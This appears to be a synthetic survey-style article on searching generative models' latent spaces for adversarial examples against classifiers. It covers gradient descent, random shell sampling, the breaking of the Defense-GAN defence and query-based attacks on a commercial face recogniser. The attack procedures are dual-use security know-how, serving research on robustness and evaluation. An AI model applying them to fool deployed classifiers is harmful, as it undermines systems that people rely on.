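# Searching the latent space of generative models for adversarial examples: gradient descent, random perturbation and their limits

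## What does it mean to search a latent space for adversarial examples?

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as "robin" or "panda" for a photograph, or "contradiction" or "neutral" for a pair of sentences. Serban, Poll and Visser (2018), in *Adversarial Examples*, write it as a function f from Rⁿ to {1, 2, …, k}, where the input is a vector of n numbers (for an image, its pixel values) and the output is the number of a class. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which compute a score for every class and return the one with the highest. An adversarial example is an input that the classifier gets wrong although its true class is clear to a person. Latent-space search is a family of methods that find such inputs by altering the vector of numbers from which a generative model produces an image or sentence, instead of altering the pixels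 or words directly.

The more common method starts from a real image x and adds a perturbation δ too small for anyone to notice. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of attacks on computer vision, shows a photograph of a robin that a standard network labels correctly with 98.23% confidence. Changing each pixel by at most 4/255 makes the same network misclassify the photograph. The attacker looks for the δ that shifts the classifier's output most while ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, where ‖·‖ measures the size of the change. Attackers mostly use one of three measures: the number of altered pixels (L0), the Euclidean distance (L2) or the largest change to any single pixel (L∞).

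The bound ε hides the change and also fixes the correct label, since a robin with invisible noise on it is still a robin. Without the bound, somebody has to judge what the new image shows. Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, call this judge an oracle o, in practice a group of human annotators, and define an unrestricted adversarial example as any realistic image x with o(x) ≠ f(x). Perturbation-based adversarial examples are the special case in which x also lies within ε of a correctly classified test image. In their example, an attacker can put stickers on an existing stop sign, but can also manufacture a new one with a different font and a smaller size, which drivers would still read as a stop sign.

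### Why leave the pixels?

One of two objections that Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017) raised to perturbing inputs directly, in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, is that the results are unnatural. A classifier in use is unlikely to meet an image with worst-case noise, so its errors on such images are little guide to how it will fail on ordinary inputs. Their altered digits look like handwriting. In one, making a vertical stroke in a "5" fainter was enough for the classifier to classify it as a "3", which at least indicates that the decision depended on that stroke.

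The other complaint is that a word cannot change by a small amount, as a pixel can by 1/255. It can only be replaced by another word, and most replacements spoil the grammar or the meaning. Zhao and colleagues therefore searched a continuous space of sentence codes. One of their tests used a classifier that decides whether a second sentence follows from a first (entailment) or contradicts it. The first sentence described a man grilling, and the second, "The man is walking his dog", contradicted it. When the search changed the second sentence to "The man is walking by the dog", the classifier switched from contradiction to entailment.

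When Song and colleagues attacked a digit classifier, the adversarial images they found by searching latent codes looked more natural than those made by changing pixels directly, but people could still usually tell them from real images. The pixel attack took repeated gradient steps, with ε raised to 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. The two attacks had nearly equal success rates, 86.0% for pixels and 86.6% for latent codes. Annotators who saw an attack image beside a real one picked out the pixel attack 92.9% of the time and the latent one 76.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

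A more recent motive for searching a latent space is durability. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Latent Transfer Attack* that optimising pixels tends to produce fine, texture-like noise, which often stops working when the image is resized or cropped and transfers poorly to other classifiers. Changes made in a latent space are smoother and broader.

All of this relies on what Serban and colleagues describe as the manifold assumption. Nearly all possible settings of the pixels are meaningless static. The images people care about occupy a thin, curved region that can be described with far fewer numbers than there are pixels, so a search that stays in that region cannot return static.

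### The search as one problem

A generator G is a network that turns a latent code z, a vector of d numbers, into an image, a sentence or some other object. The set of all codes is its latent space. In a generative adversarial network, or GAN, the generator trains against a second network, which is trained to distinguish the generator's outputs from real data. The training codes come from a simple distribution called the prior, usually a standard normal in every coordinate. Some generators also take a class label y, so G(z, y) should be an image of class y. An autoencoder consists of an encoder trained to compress real inputs into codes and a decoder trained to restore the inputs from those codes. The decoder then serves as G. A GAN has no encoder, but one can train an inverter for it, a network E for which G(E(x)) is close to the input x.

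Codes are usually much smaller than the images or sentences they represent. Zhao and colleagues used codes of 64 numbers for 784-pixel images of digits, 128 for colour photographs of churches and towers, and 100 for sentences.

With these parts in place the task is to find a code z such that the target classifier f gets G(z) wrong while z remains a code that the generator can be expected to handle. In a form that covers most of the methods, the search minimises

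m(z) + λ·R(z), where m(z) = f_y(G(z)) − max over j ≠ y of f_j(G(z)).

Here f_j is the classifier's score for class j, and y is the object's intended class. The margin m is the score of class y minus the highest other score, so it is negative when the classifier makes a mistake. The penalty R grows as z becomes implausible, and λ sets its weight. Individual papers replace the margin with a related loss or turn one of the two terms into a hard constraint.

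They differ more in what R measures. Song and colleagues start without an image. They choose a class, draw a random code z⁰ from the prior, and penalise any coordinate that moves more than a small amount from its value in z⁰. Without this penalty, the optimisation might produce the same image for a class every time. A second classifier must also still assign the image to the intended class. *AT-GAN* (2019) argues that this second classifier cannot guarantee a realistic image, so people still need to check the output, as they did in Song and colleagues' work.

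Zhao and colleagues start from a given input x and ask for the nearest code that changes the prediction:

z* = argmin ‖z − E(x)‖ subject to f(G(z)) ≠ f(x).

The condition compares two outputs of the classifier without using the true class, so if f was already wrong about x, the change may correct it. *Unrestricted Black-box Adversarial Attack Using GAN with Limited Queries* (Na, Ji and Kim, 2022) poses a targeted version for faces, in which the classifier must return a specific wrong identity while the code is as close as possible to that of a source photograph.

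When the search starts from a real input x, the inverter's imperfections may cause the classifier to treat G(E(x)) differently from x before the search begins. Na and colleagues ran their experiments only on images where the two predictions agreed. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) lists these reconstruction errors among the main weaknesses of its method, along with the need for a generator specialised in one kind of image, such as faces.

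### How long is a plausible code?

A code that is plausible under a standard normal prior typically has a length near √d, where d is the number of coordinates. Each squared coordinate averages 1, so the squared length averages d. Hardly any code drawn from the prior is short, even though the density is highest at the all-zero code. Wegner (2021), in *Lecture Notes on High-Dimensional Data*, proves that the average length differs from √d by at most 1/√d, and that the variance of the length stays below 2 however large d is.

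For d = 100, a code's length is therefore about 10, with a standard deviation of roughly 0.7. A generator trained on such codes has practically never received one of length 2 or 20, so its training does not determine its output for them. Two independently drawn codes are also far apart, at a distance of about √(2d), or 14.1 for d = 100, and the point halfway between them has a length of only about 7.

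Search steps can take a code well outside the usual range of lengths. Adding standard normal noise to every coordinate of a 100-number code increases its length from about 10 to about 14. Noise a tenth as large adds only about 0.05 in one step, but a hundred such steps, if all are accepted, also bring the length to about 14. A penalty on length has the opposite problem, because it pulls the code towards zero. To keep codes typical of the prior, a search has to hold their length near √d, for instance by rescaling the code after each step.

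The rule describes codes drawn from a normal prior, and codes from an encoder need not follow it. *Aligning Latent Geometry for Spherical Flow Matching in Image Generation* (2026) reports average code lengths of 0.94√d and 0.95√d for the image autoencoders FLUX.2 and VA-VAE, but only 0.35√d for a third, REPA-E FLUX.1. In the same paper, replacing only a code's length with that of another code left the decoded image close to the original, while replacing only its direction changed the image almost as much as swapping the entire code.

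### One candidate or many, fixed or random

Nesmachnow and Toutouh (2025), in *Adversarial attacks to image classification systems using evolutionary algorithms*, divide existing searches into trajectory-based and population-based. A trajectory-based search moves a single code step by step, while a population-based search keeps many codes and combines or selects among them. An evolutionary algorithm, for example, keeps the highest-scoring codes, combines pairs of them, adds noise and repeats. A hundred descents run in parallel are still trajectory-based if no run affects another.

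A different distinction concerns chance. Gradient descent computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest and takes a step the other way:

z ← z − η∇L(z),

where L is the quantity to minimise and η the step size. Once the starting code and the step size are fixed, so is every later code. That makes it a deterministic search. The simplest random search proposes z + σu, where u is a vector of normal noise and σ its scale, and keeps the proposal if it lowers the loss. Two runs from the same code part company at the first step. Yet this search also holds a single candidate, so it is just as trajectory-based as gradient descent.

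People often run the two distinctions together, and real methods blur them further. Song and colleagues draw the starting code at random and then descend from it, so chance enters once, at the beginning; a new draw gives a restart. Shaar and colleagues follow gradients from the code of a real image, but at every step they average the loss over four randomly resized and cropped versions of the decoded picture. Their search keeps one candidate, uses gradients and is not deterministic. (They fix the random seed, which makes any program repeat itself and does not change the kind of search it is.)

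Searches also differ in the access they need to the classifier. A white-box attacker has the classifier's weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker sees only its outputs. Na and colleagues divide black-box access into score-based, where the classifier returns a score for every class, and decision-based, where it returns only the winning label. The attacker may also compute gradients on a substitute classifier and hope that the result works on the target too, as Shaar and colleagues do.

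| Method | Candidates kept | Chance after the start? | Access to the target classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient search from a random code (Song and colleagues) | One | No | Weights and gradients |
| Gradient search with random resizing and cropping (Shaar and colleagues) | One | Yes | None; gradients of a substitute |
| Random sampling around an input's code (Zhao and colleagues) | One fixed centre | Yes | Labels |
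| Search along the decision boundary (Na and colleagues) | One | Yes | Top label |
| Local search with random steps and restarts (Nesmachnow and Toutouh) | One at a time | Yes | Scores |
| Evolutionary search (Nesmachnow and Toutouh) | A population | Yes | Scores |

The sampling method of Zhao and colleagues does not fit the first column well. It draws many codes around the input's code and keeps the nearest one that changes the prediction. Because it does not generate new codes from earlier ones, it is closer to the trajectory-based searches than to the evolutionary one.

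### The charge against deterministic search

Nesmachnow and Toutouh say that deterministic search is computationally efficient, but that its outcome depends heavily on the initial candidate. They add that it "may get stuck in local optima" and does not apply to non-differentiable or discontinuous functions. A local optimum is a code that no small step improves, although better codes exist elsewhere.

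The objection about differentiability is about gradients and has little to do with determinism. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes attacks that estimate a slope from scores alone, by nudging one coordinate up and then down and comparing the losses. Doing this for every coordinate in a fixed order gives a deterministic search that doesn't require access to a gradient. The search still needs a loss that changes with small nudges. A classifier that returns only a label doesn't provide one, because a small step leaves the label unchanged almost everywhere.

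Whether an attacker can use gradients depends on the target and the generator. Gradients are available when both are neural networks that handle images and the attacker has the weights. A random forest, which takes a vote among decision trees and was one of the targets of Zhao and colleagues, has no useful gradients. Gradients are also harder to use with sentences, because the generator has to pick whole words, so its output jumps even when the latent code changes smoothly.

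Dependence on the starting point and local optima are harder to assess from first principles, and they are not unique to deterministic methods. A random search that accepts only improvements and takes only small steps can stall in the same places. Restarting the search can solve either problem if a fair share of starting codes lead to an error and each run takes little compute. The problem is serious if most starts fail, or if the task is to alter one particular input whose code fixes the starting point.

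Nesmachnow and Toutouh make this criticism in a review of earlier work and do not test it on gradient descent; their experiments compare the evolutionary algorithm with the restarted local search in the table. They do argue that trouble is likely because latent spaces have many dimensions and no clear structure to show which directions are useful. The number of dimensions is a weak argument, since their own generators take codes of 100 and 80 numbers, while gradient attacks on pixels work on many hundreds or thousands. Song and colleagues argue that extra dimensions even help the attacker. If the classifier's score is roughly linear in the code, shifting each of m coordinates by ε in its most damaging direction changes the score by an amount that grows with ε·m. The lack of structure is a stronger argument, because a linear approximation holds only near the starting code.

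*Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018), which Nesmachnow and Toutouh cite as trajectory-based, does not search a latent space. It introduced AdvGAN, a network that takes an image x and outputs a perturbation G(x) for the attacker to add to it. Training minimises the sum of three losses. The first falls as the target classifier moves towards the wrong class, the second falls as x + G(x) becomes harder to tell from real images, and the third penalises perturbations above a chosen size. All the optimisation happens during training and adjusts the network's weights. Afterwards, each new image takes a single pass through the network, with no further access to the target. Xiao and colleagues report generating 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds, compared with more than three hours for a method that optimises each one separately,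 but the AdvGAN figure excludes training time.

Latent search is easily confused with AdvGAN because both use a generative network to produce adversarial examples. Guo and colleagues divide attacks into those that optimise a single input and those that train a generative model to produce deceptive ones. Latent search has features of both, since it optimises one input at a time but does so through a generator trained for another purpose. AdvGAN's outputs are small perturbations of existing images, a restriction that Song and colleagues set out to remove. AdvGAN also has no initial code on which the result could depend, and it can get stuck in a local optimum only during training, which would then affect every image it later attacks.

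## How does gradient descent search a latent space?

A gradient step requires the slope of the loss with respect to each number in the code. The code affects the loss only through the image, so this slope combines two others: how the image responds to the code, and how the loss responds to the image. Let x = G(z) be an image of n pixel values made from a code of d numbers. A small change Δz in the code changes the image by about JΔz. Here J is the generator's Jacobian, a table with n rows and d columns whose entry in row i and column j is the rate at which pixel i changes with code number j. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, the loss changes by g·(JΔz), which equals (Jᵀg)·Δz. The gradient with respect to the code is therefore

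∇_z L = Jᵀg, where g = ∇_x L.

This is the chain rule, which software applies by backpropagation. It works backwards through the classifier to obtain g and then through the generator, without computing J explicitly. The search changes only the code, not the weights of either network.

### Which changes survive

Each number in Jᵀg is the inner product of g with one column of J, which describes how the image changes when one number in the code changes. Any part of g that is orthogonal to every column therefore contributes nothing. A step of size η changes the image by about −ηJJᵀg. This is a linear combination of the columns, so to a first approximation the image changes only in ways the generator can produce.

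In a small example, an image has three pixels and its code has two numbers. The first number brightens pixels 1 and 2 together at a rate of 1, and the second brightens pixel 3 at a rate of 2. If g = (3, −3, 1), the loss falls fastest when pixel 1 darkens and pixel 2 brightens. A pixel attack with η = 0.1 changes the image by (−0.3, 0.3, −0.1). For a latent search with the same η, Jᵀg = (3 − 3, 2) = (0, 2), so the code changes by (0, −0.2) and the image by (0, 0, −0.4). The generator cannot move pixels 1 and 2 in opposite directions, so the largest part of the classifier's gradient has no effect on the search. Pixel 3 moves four times as far as in the pixel attack because the rate of 2 multiplies the change twice, once in the gradient and once when the generator decodes the new code.

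In *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Peng, Han and colleagues (2025) describe the generator as a filter that removes noise from the classifier's gradient. They studied model inversion, in which an attacker uses a trained classifier to reconstruct typical members of a class, such as a particular person's face. This goal differs from finding errors, but the gradient passes through the generator in the same way. They measured how much of g survives as the cosine of the angle between g and its projection onto the span of the columns of J. A random vector would score about √(d/n), or 0.05 for a code of 512 numbers and a colour image of 256 × 256 pixels. The gradients of ordinary classifiers scored only slightly higher, and the score stayed low throughout the search even as the classifier's confidence in the target class rose steadily. A latent search can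 evidently succeed even when it discards most of the classifier's gradient.

A more exact result holds for smooth, invertible generators, such as flow and diffusion models, which turn noise into an object by following a differential equation. Winkler, Leaver Fay and colleagues (2026), in *Diffeomorphic Optimization*, prove that a gradient step in the latent space is equivalent to a gradient step along the surface of generated objects, up to a correction proportional to the square of the step size. Distances on that surface are measured in the latent space, so steps are longer in directions where the generator stretches its codes, as with pixel 3 above. Staying on the surface does not guarantee a realistic result, because it also includes the outputs of codes far longer or shorter than any the generator received in training.

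### The search of Song and colleagues, term by term

Song and colleagues used a GAN that takes a class label as well as a code. Their procedure for making an image of class y that the classifier assigns to a chosen wrong class t runs as follows:

1. Draw a starting code z⁰ from the prior and set z = z⁰.
2. Decode G(z, y), run the target classifier on it and compute the loss.
3. Propagate the gradient back to the code and take a step, z ← z − η∇_z L.
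4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times, between 100 and 500 in their experiments.
5. Run the classifier on the final image. If it returns t, stop. Otherwise go back to step 1.

The loss has three terms, L = L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂. The first is

L₀ = −log f(t | G(z, y)),

where f(t | x) is the classifier's confidence that x belongs to class t. It is 4.6 when that confidence is 1% and 0.7 when it is 50%. If any wrong class will do, they use whichever wrong class has the highest confidence at the time.

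The second term keeps the code near its starting point:

L₁ = (1/d) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0).

The penalty is zero while every number in the code stays within ε of its initial value, and beyond that it grows in proportion to the excess. The limit is soft, so a strong enough gradient from the classifier can still move the code past it. Numbers drawn from the prior are typically about 1 in size, and ε was much smaller: 0.1 for handwritten digits and 0.01 for photographs of house numbers. For photographs of faces, which the classifier sorted into male and female, ε was 0.001 when the wrong answer was "male" and 0.1 when it was "female".

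The term is meant to keep runs from all ending at the same image, a risk that Song and colleagues mention but do not measure. If the risk is real, it complicates the complaint that gradient descent depends too heavily on its starting point, because Song and colleagues added some of that dependence deliberately.

The third term is meant to preserve the intended class:

L₂ = −log c(y | G(z, y)).

Here c is the auxiliary classifier, which learns to recognise the classes while the GAN is training. The term helps only if c does not make the same mistakes as f, and Song and colleagues hypothesise that c and f are relatively uncorrelated. But in all their experiments on handwritten digits they set λ₂ to 0, so only the label y given to the generator and the closeness to z⁰ kept those images in their class.

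They give a reason why that might be enough. A generator turns a few numbers into many pixels, and a classifier turns those pixels into a few scores. If both behave like random matrices with independent, bounded entries, a small change to the input changes the generator's average output less than the classifier's. When the two disagree after a small move in the latent space, the classifier is therefore more likely to be wrong. Trained networks are not random matrices, so this argument is a reason to expect valid images, but the images still need to be checked.

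The table gives success rates against classifiers trained with pixel-level adversarial examples. The columns are not directly comparable, because the pixel attacks could target any wrong class but had to stay within a small perturbation.

| Task | Pixel attack | Latent search | Latent search with added pixel noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10.4% | 85.2% | 85.0% |
| House numbers | 59.9% | 84.2% | 91.6% |
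| Faces | 20.5% | 91.1% | 86.7% |

Each latent rate is the proportion of images that human annotators assigned to the intended class. Step 5 draws new codes until an image fools the classifier, so the annotators saw only images that had already fooled it. The rate therefore doesn't measure how many starting codes failed.

Song and colleagues also attacked certified defences, which come with a proof that no perturbation below a given size can change the prediction on certain images. One defence's proof covered 94.2% of test digits at a perturbation of 0.1, so no pixel attack of that size could succeed on more than 5.8% of them. The latent search succeeded 88.8% of the time. The two results are consistent because the proof doesn't cover newly generated images.

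The last column of the table refers to a variant that adds a small trainable perturbation to the image:

G(z, y) + ε_a·tanh(τ).

Here τ contains one number for each pixel value, and because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no pixel value can change by more than ε_a. The search descends on z and τ together. The gradient for τ does not pass through the generator, so this variant can make the pixel-level changes that J filters out. An ordinary pixel attack is the special case in which the "generator" looks up a test image and only τ changes.

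The added noise made little difference to the attack on digits, helped it on house numbers and hurt it on faces, but it did make the digits transfer better to other classifiers. Four of the five that Song and colleagues tried made more mistakes on the noisy digits, and one certified classifier's accuracy was 63.0% with noise and 84.3% without. They assume that the noise is too small to notice, which is plausible for the 0.03 they used on house numbers and faces. But on digits they used 0.3, almost the size of the pixel attack that annotators usually spotted.

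### Letting the code travel

The penalty L₁ keeps a code plausible by holding it near a plausible starting point. In *Synthesizing Unrestricted False Positive Adversarial Objects Using Generative Models*, Kotuliak, Schönborn and Dan (2020) instead let the code move any distance, provided that it still resembles a draw from the prior. They attacked detectors that find traffic signs in street scenes, aiming to make a company logo that the detector would report as a sign. They used an existing GAN for logos without retraining it.

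At every step they compute the mean μ and the variance σ² of the numbers in z. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another, between a normal distribution with that mean and variance and the standard normal:

R(z) = (σ² + μ² − 1)/2 − log σ.

The sum σ² + μ² is the average of the squared numbers in the code, or ‖z‖²/d. The penalty is zero when the mean is 0 and the length is √d. Unlike a plain penalty on length, it grows when the code is too short as well as when it is too long. But it depends only on the mean and variance, so a code with one number equal to 10 and ninety-nine equal to 0 would have a penalty of just 0.005, though no one would ever draw it from the prior.

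When Kotuliak and colleagues switched the penalty off, the logos looked artificial. With the penalty on, the search succeeded within 2,000 steps in 67% and 76% of attempts on two detectors of similar design and in 5% on a third. These rates are out of all attempts, including failed runs, unlike those of Song and colleagues. Randomly varying the logo's position, size, brightness and smoothness during the search raised the success rate by 10%, which Kotuliak and colleagues attribute to broader exploration of the latent space.

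### Starting from a real image

Both of these searches begin with a random code. Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis (2020), in *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models*, wanted to measure how far one must move from an ordinary image before a classifier fails, so most of their tests start from the code z₀ = E(x) of a real photograph. They first define what it means to add noise to a code without making it atypical:

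z′ = (z₀ + s·u)/√(1 + s²),

where u is standard normal noise and s its strength. The division offsets the extra length that noise adds to a code, so if z₀ follows the prior, z′ does too, for any s.

The formula shrinks z₀ and then adds normal noise. The likelihood of a noise vector Δ depends only on its length, so all vectors above a given likelihood form a ball around the shrunken code. Searching for a reasonably likely perturbation that fools the classifier therefore means minimising the margin m over all Δ with ‖Δ‖/√d ≤ ρ. Dividing by √d expresses the radius ρ as a fraction of a typical code's length.

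Projected gradient descent searches a ball in the latent space for a code with a negative margin. The search starts at a random point in the ball, rescales each gradient to a fixed length and takes a step. If the step leaves the ball, the search moves the code back to the nearest point on the surface. It stops as soon as the margin is negative. To find the smallest perturbation that works, the search starts at the centre instead, with a large radius of 2.5 and small steps, then runs again with the radius reduced to the length of the solution just found.

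This yields two measures. Latent severity is the average length of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Latent adversarial accuracy is the share of images on which the classifier withstands the search at a fixed radius. Buzhinsky and colleagues computed both from 600 images per classifier, using codes of real photographs and, separately, random codes. They trained five classifiers for each of three tasks: recognising digits, telling male from female faces and telling bedrooms from churches. These are the results for photographs of faces, with s = 0.5:

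| Training of the classifier | Accuracy on unaltered photographs | Smallest pixel change (average) | Smallest latent change (average) | Withstands latent search at ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass through the data | 95.0% | 0.0037 | 0.0801 | 22.7% |
| Ordinary | 97.5% | 0.0041 | 0.0972 | 32.8% |
| With routine image alterations | 96.5% | 0.0033 | 0.0914 | 30.5% |
| With visible noise | 96.8% | 0.0143 | 0.0957 | 31.5% |
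| With both | 94.7% | 0.0135 | 0.0828 | 24.3% |

Training with visible noise more than tripled the pixel change an attacker needed, but the latent change needed stayed about the same. Latent robustness rose and fell with ordinary accuracy. The bedroom and church classifiers showed a similar pattern, but on digits, pixel and latent robustness were correlated. Buzhinsky and colleagues speculate that accuracy measures how well a classifier handles random natural images, while latent robustness measures how well it handles the worst natural images nearby. Ten classifiers on two tasks are weak evidence for a general rule, and all ten were small, with about 300,000 adjustable weights.

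The latent perturbations that fooled the noise-trained face and scene classifiers were no larger in latent space than those that fooled the other classifiers, but they changed the decoded image more, which reflects the noise-trained classifiers' resistance to pixel attacks.

The smallest successful perturbation averaged less than a tenth of a code's typical length on faces and about a third on digits. The face images often barely changed. The digit perturbations made the code much longer and moved it into regions where the generator had little training. For faces at s = 0.5, about half of the smallest perturbations caused visible flaws, even though the altered codes had a plausible length and were more likely under the prior than the originals. Shrinking the code further, with s = 1, improved the images.

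The measures also tend to overestimate robustness, because a gradient search may miss the nearest error. Buzhinsky and colleagues used up to 12 restarts to reduce this risk. Random noise of the same kind found errors far less efficiently, and they kept it as a measure of how stable a prediction is.

### Searching for pairs, and the defeat of Defense-GAN

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, dispense with both the starting image and the intended class. They look for two codes whose images are nearly the same but whose classifications differ:

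maximise D(f(G(z)), f(G(z′))) subject to ‖G(z) − G(z′)‖ ≤ r,

where D measures how much the classifier's two outputs disagree. If a person would give both images the same label, at least one of the classifications is wrong, and nobody has to say in advance what the label is. The search moves both codes by gradient steps and also adjusts the weight of a penalty on their distance, raising it while the images are too far apart.

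After 10,000 steps on photographs of faces, 93% of the pairs were close enough together, and the classifier labelled the two faces differently in 57% of those pairs. The two faces often differed slightly in a relevant feature, such as facial hair, so some pairs may lie on either side of a boundary that people would also find hard to draw.

The idea came from an attempt to defeat a type of defence that itself uses a generator. Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa introduced one such defence, Defense-GAN, in 2018. Given an input x, Defense-GAN runs gradient descent over codes, from several random starts, to find the code z* that makes G(z*) as close as possible to x. The classifier then labels G(z*) instead of x. A generator trained on real digits should be unable to reproduce adversarial noise, so this projection onto the generator's range should remove it. The projection also obstructs gradient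 attacks, because an attacker cannot easily differentiate through such a long optimisation.

The distance r follows from how such a defence works. Suppose the generator can reproduce every relevant input to within a distance a, and the attacker may move the input by up to ε. By the triangle inequality, the images that the classifier receives before and after the attack are at most 2a + ε apart. If the classifier gives the same label to both images in every generated pair that close together, no attack of this size can change the label. But finding a pair with different labels does not prove that an attack would succeed, because the pair need not resemble any real input and the defence's own descent may settle on other codes. When Jalal and colleagues passed their pairs of faces through the complete defence, both faces in every pair received the same label.

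The attack on Defense-GAN for actual test images therefore used a modified search with a single free code. Given a real digit x, the search looks for a code ẑ such that G(ẑ) stays within a fixed distance of x and the classifier misclassifies G(ẑ). It starts from the code that best reproduces x. At each step it averages the loss over 100 copies of G(ẑ) with different random noise, because the defence will recover a code close to ẑ but not identical to it. The search runs several times and keeps the best result.

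Defense-GAN's designers claimed 96% accuracy under attack. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner reduced that to 55% in 2018. The new search reduced it to 3% on the 10,000 test digits, using the same defence settings as the 2018 attack and limiting distortion to that attack's average. With the designers' settings, under which the projection takes fewer steps and varies more from run to run, accuracy fell to 5%.

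The attack works because the adversarial image is already an output of the generator. Projecting it onto the generator's range returns almost the same image, so the classifier still mislabels it. The defence was based on the assumption that the generator could not produce adversarial examples, but a latent search looks for them among the generator's own outputs.

### Did fewer dimensions help?

Jalal and colleagues argue for searching over latent codes, mainly in connection with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from the attacks made against it. Each round of training includes a search for the classifier's errors, and the classifier learns more when that search is better. Searching over two short codes is easier than searching over all the pixels. It also makes the search for pairs of images possible, since most pairs of arbitrary pixel images are noise.

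They tested this by alternating ordinary adversarial training on digits with updates based on the pairs. Against pixel attacks of Euclidean length 1.5, the resulting classifier correctly labeled 96.26% of test digits, compared with 91.88% for the best earlier method. At length 2.5, larger than any pixel attack in its training, it scored 95.21%, while the next best method scored 76.09%. This comparison used only one type of pixel attack, and Defense-GAN had also looked strong until someone attacked it in a different way.

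Jalal and colleagues did not compare codes of different sizes, so neither result isolates the effect of dimension. They also describe the earlier attack on Defense-GAN as a one-sided version of their own search, so a smaller search space alone cannot explain the fall from 55% to 3%. Averaging over noise may have contributed more.

A small latent space is a handicap for attacks that must stay very close to a given photograph. The outputs of a generator with d code numbers form a surface of at most d dimensions among all possible images, and that surface often misses the region near the photograph where the classifier errs. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* proposes decoding two codes and adding the difference between the resulting images to the photograph. The set of all such differences can have up to 2d dimensions, but the encoder fixes the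 second code for any one photograph, so the attack still searches at most d dimensions. Adding the difference shifts the surface so that it passes exactly through the photograph.

### What later work has found

The experiments of Song, Buzhinsky and Jalal date from 2018 to 2020 and used images no larger than 128 × 128 pixels. Later work uses the same update rule. Shaar and colleagues run it through the decoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. Researchers also use it to explain classifiers. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) encodes a real image and follows the gradient of the classifier's output until the output reaches a chosen value. The result is a counterfactual explanation, an altered input that shows what would have led to a different prediction.

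This second literature has examined more closely what happens to the image on the way. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) warns that plain latent steps can take the code to places where the generator has to extrapolate beyond its training data. It proposes correcting each step for the way the generator stretches the latent space. In its simplest form the corrected step is

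z ← z − η(JᵀJ)⁻¹Jᵀg.

In the three-pixel example, pixel 3 now changes by 0.1, as in the pixel attack, instead of 0.4. The full method also penalizes movement wherever the generator's output is uncertain.

Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, compared these methods on photographs of cats, dogs and wild animals, using the image generator StyleGAN2. Plain latent gradient descent changed the classifier's prediction on 92% of images, and the corrected version on 96%. The difference in image quality was larger, with plain descent scoring 23.5 and the corrected version 12.9 on a standard measure of distance from real photographs (lower is better). In other tests on faces and plant leaves, plain descent produced a stretched face with distortions under the chin and a leaf with an unnatural spike.

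The method that Zaher and colleagues propose scored 8.3 and changed 95% of predictions. It optimises an entire path of codes from the original image to a real example of the other class, and measures the path's length with the internal features of a classifier trained to resist adversarial attacks. Zaher and colleagues judge the resulting images as explanations, so their verdicts need reinterpreting for a search for the classifier's errors. A distorted face is useless for both purposes, but an image that still plainly shows a cat and is now classified as "dog" fails only as an explanation, since it is the kind of error the search is looking for.

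Jalal and Buzhinsky both hoped that examples from a latent search would make good training data, and newer evidence supports this. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) studies classifiers that distinguish AI-generated images from real ones and often fail on images from unfamiliar generators. Training on pixel-level adversarial examples improved their performance on such images. Training on examples found by altering the generator's initial noise improved it substantially more.

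## How can the search work without the classifier's gradients?

Backpropagation can guide a latent search only if every step from the latent code to the loss has a usable gradient. Random forests fail this condition because they compare pixel values with fixed thresholds, and sentence generators do because they pick whole words. A commercial service may run an ordinary neural network but return only its scores or only the winning label, so the attacker can't backpropagate through it.

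In all three cases, an attacker can still decode a latent code, submit the result to the classifier and record the output. This treats the generator and classifier as one function from latent codes to outputs. The cost depends on the number of queries. Clarifai, a company that sells image recognition, charged $0.001 per query when Na and colleagues attacked its celebrity recogniser, so 20,000 queries would cost $20 and a million would cost $1,000.

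### Sampling in shells

The plainest method needs only labels. Zhao and colleagues call it iterative stochastic search, and it works outwards from the code of the input x:

1. Compute the code z′ = E(x), record the classifier's label for x, and set the radius r to 0.
2. Draw N random vectors with lengths between r and r + Δr. Add each one to z′, decode the result and query the classifier.
3. If any of the labels differ from the label of x, return the code nearest to z′ among those that changed it.
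4. Otherwise increase r by Δr and go back to step 2.

For images they set N to 5,000 and Δr to 0.01. Reaching a distance of 1 therefore takes 100 shells and 500,000 queries. (For sentences they drew only 100 samples per shell.)

Their faster method, hybrid shrinking search, works inwards. It begins with a wide ball of radius r around z′ and draws N samples at distances from z′ between a lower limit l, initially 0, and r. If any change the label, the distance of the nearest one becomes the new r, and l returns to 0. If none do, l moves halfway towards r, so the next N samples come from the outer part of the ball. Once the gap between l and r is smaller than Δr, the search samples thin shells just inside r, moving inwards by Δr after each shell in which no sample changes the label. It stops after a set number of such shells in a row. Zhao and colleagues found it about four times as fast as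 the outward search, with similar results.

Zhao and colleagues used the shrinking search to measure how far a code must move before a classifier's output changes. On 100 test digits, with codes of 64 numbers, the average distance was 1.24 for a random forest of five trees and 1.61 for LeNet, a small neural network. These distances are roughly 15% and 20% of the length of a typical code, which is 8. LeNet needed the larger change on 78% of the digits. It was also more accurate, at 98.71% against 90.45%, and across 80 further networks the average distance rose with test accuracy. They suggest using the distance to compare classifiers when no labelled data are available. In a small survey, people judged the digit that fooled the forest to be closer to the original than the one that fooled LeNet 87% of the time, which agrees with the latent distances.

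### What the guarantee is worth

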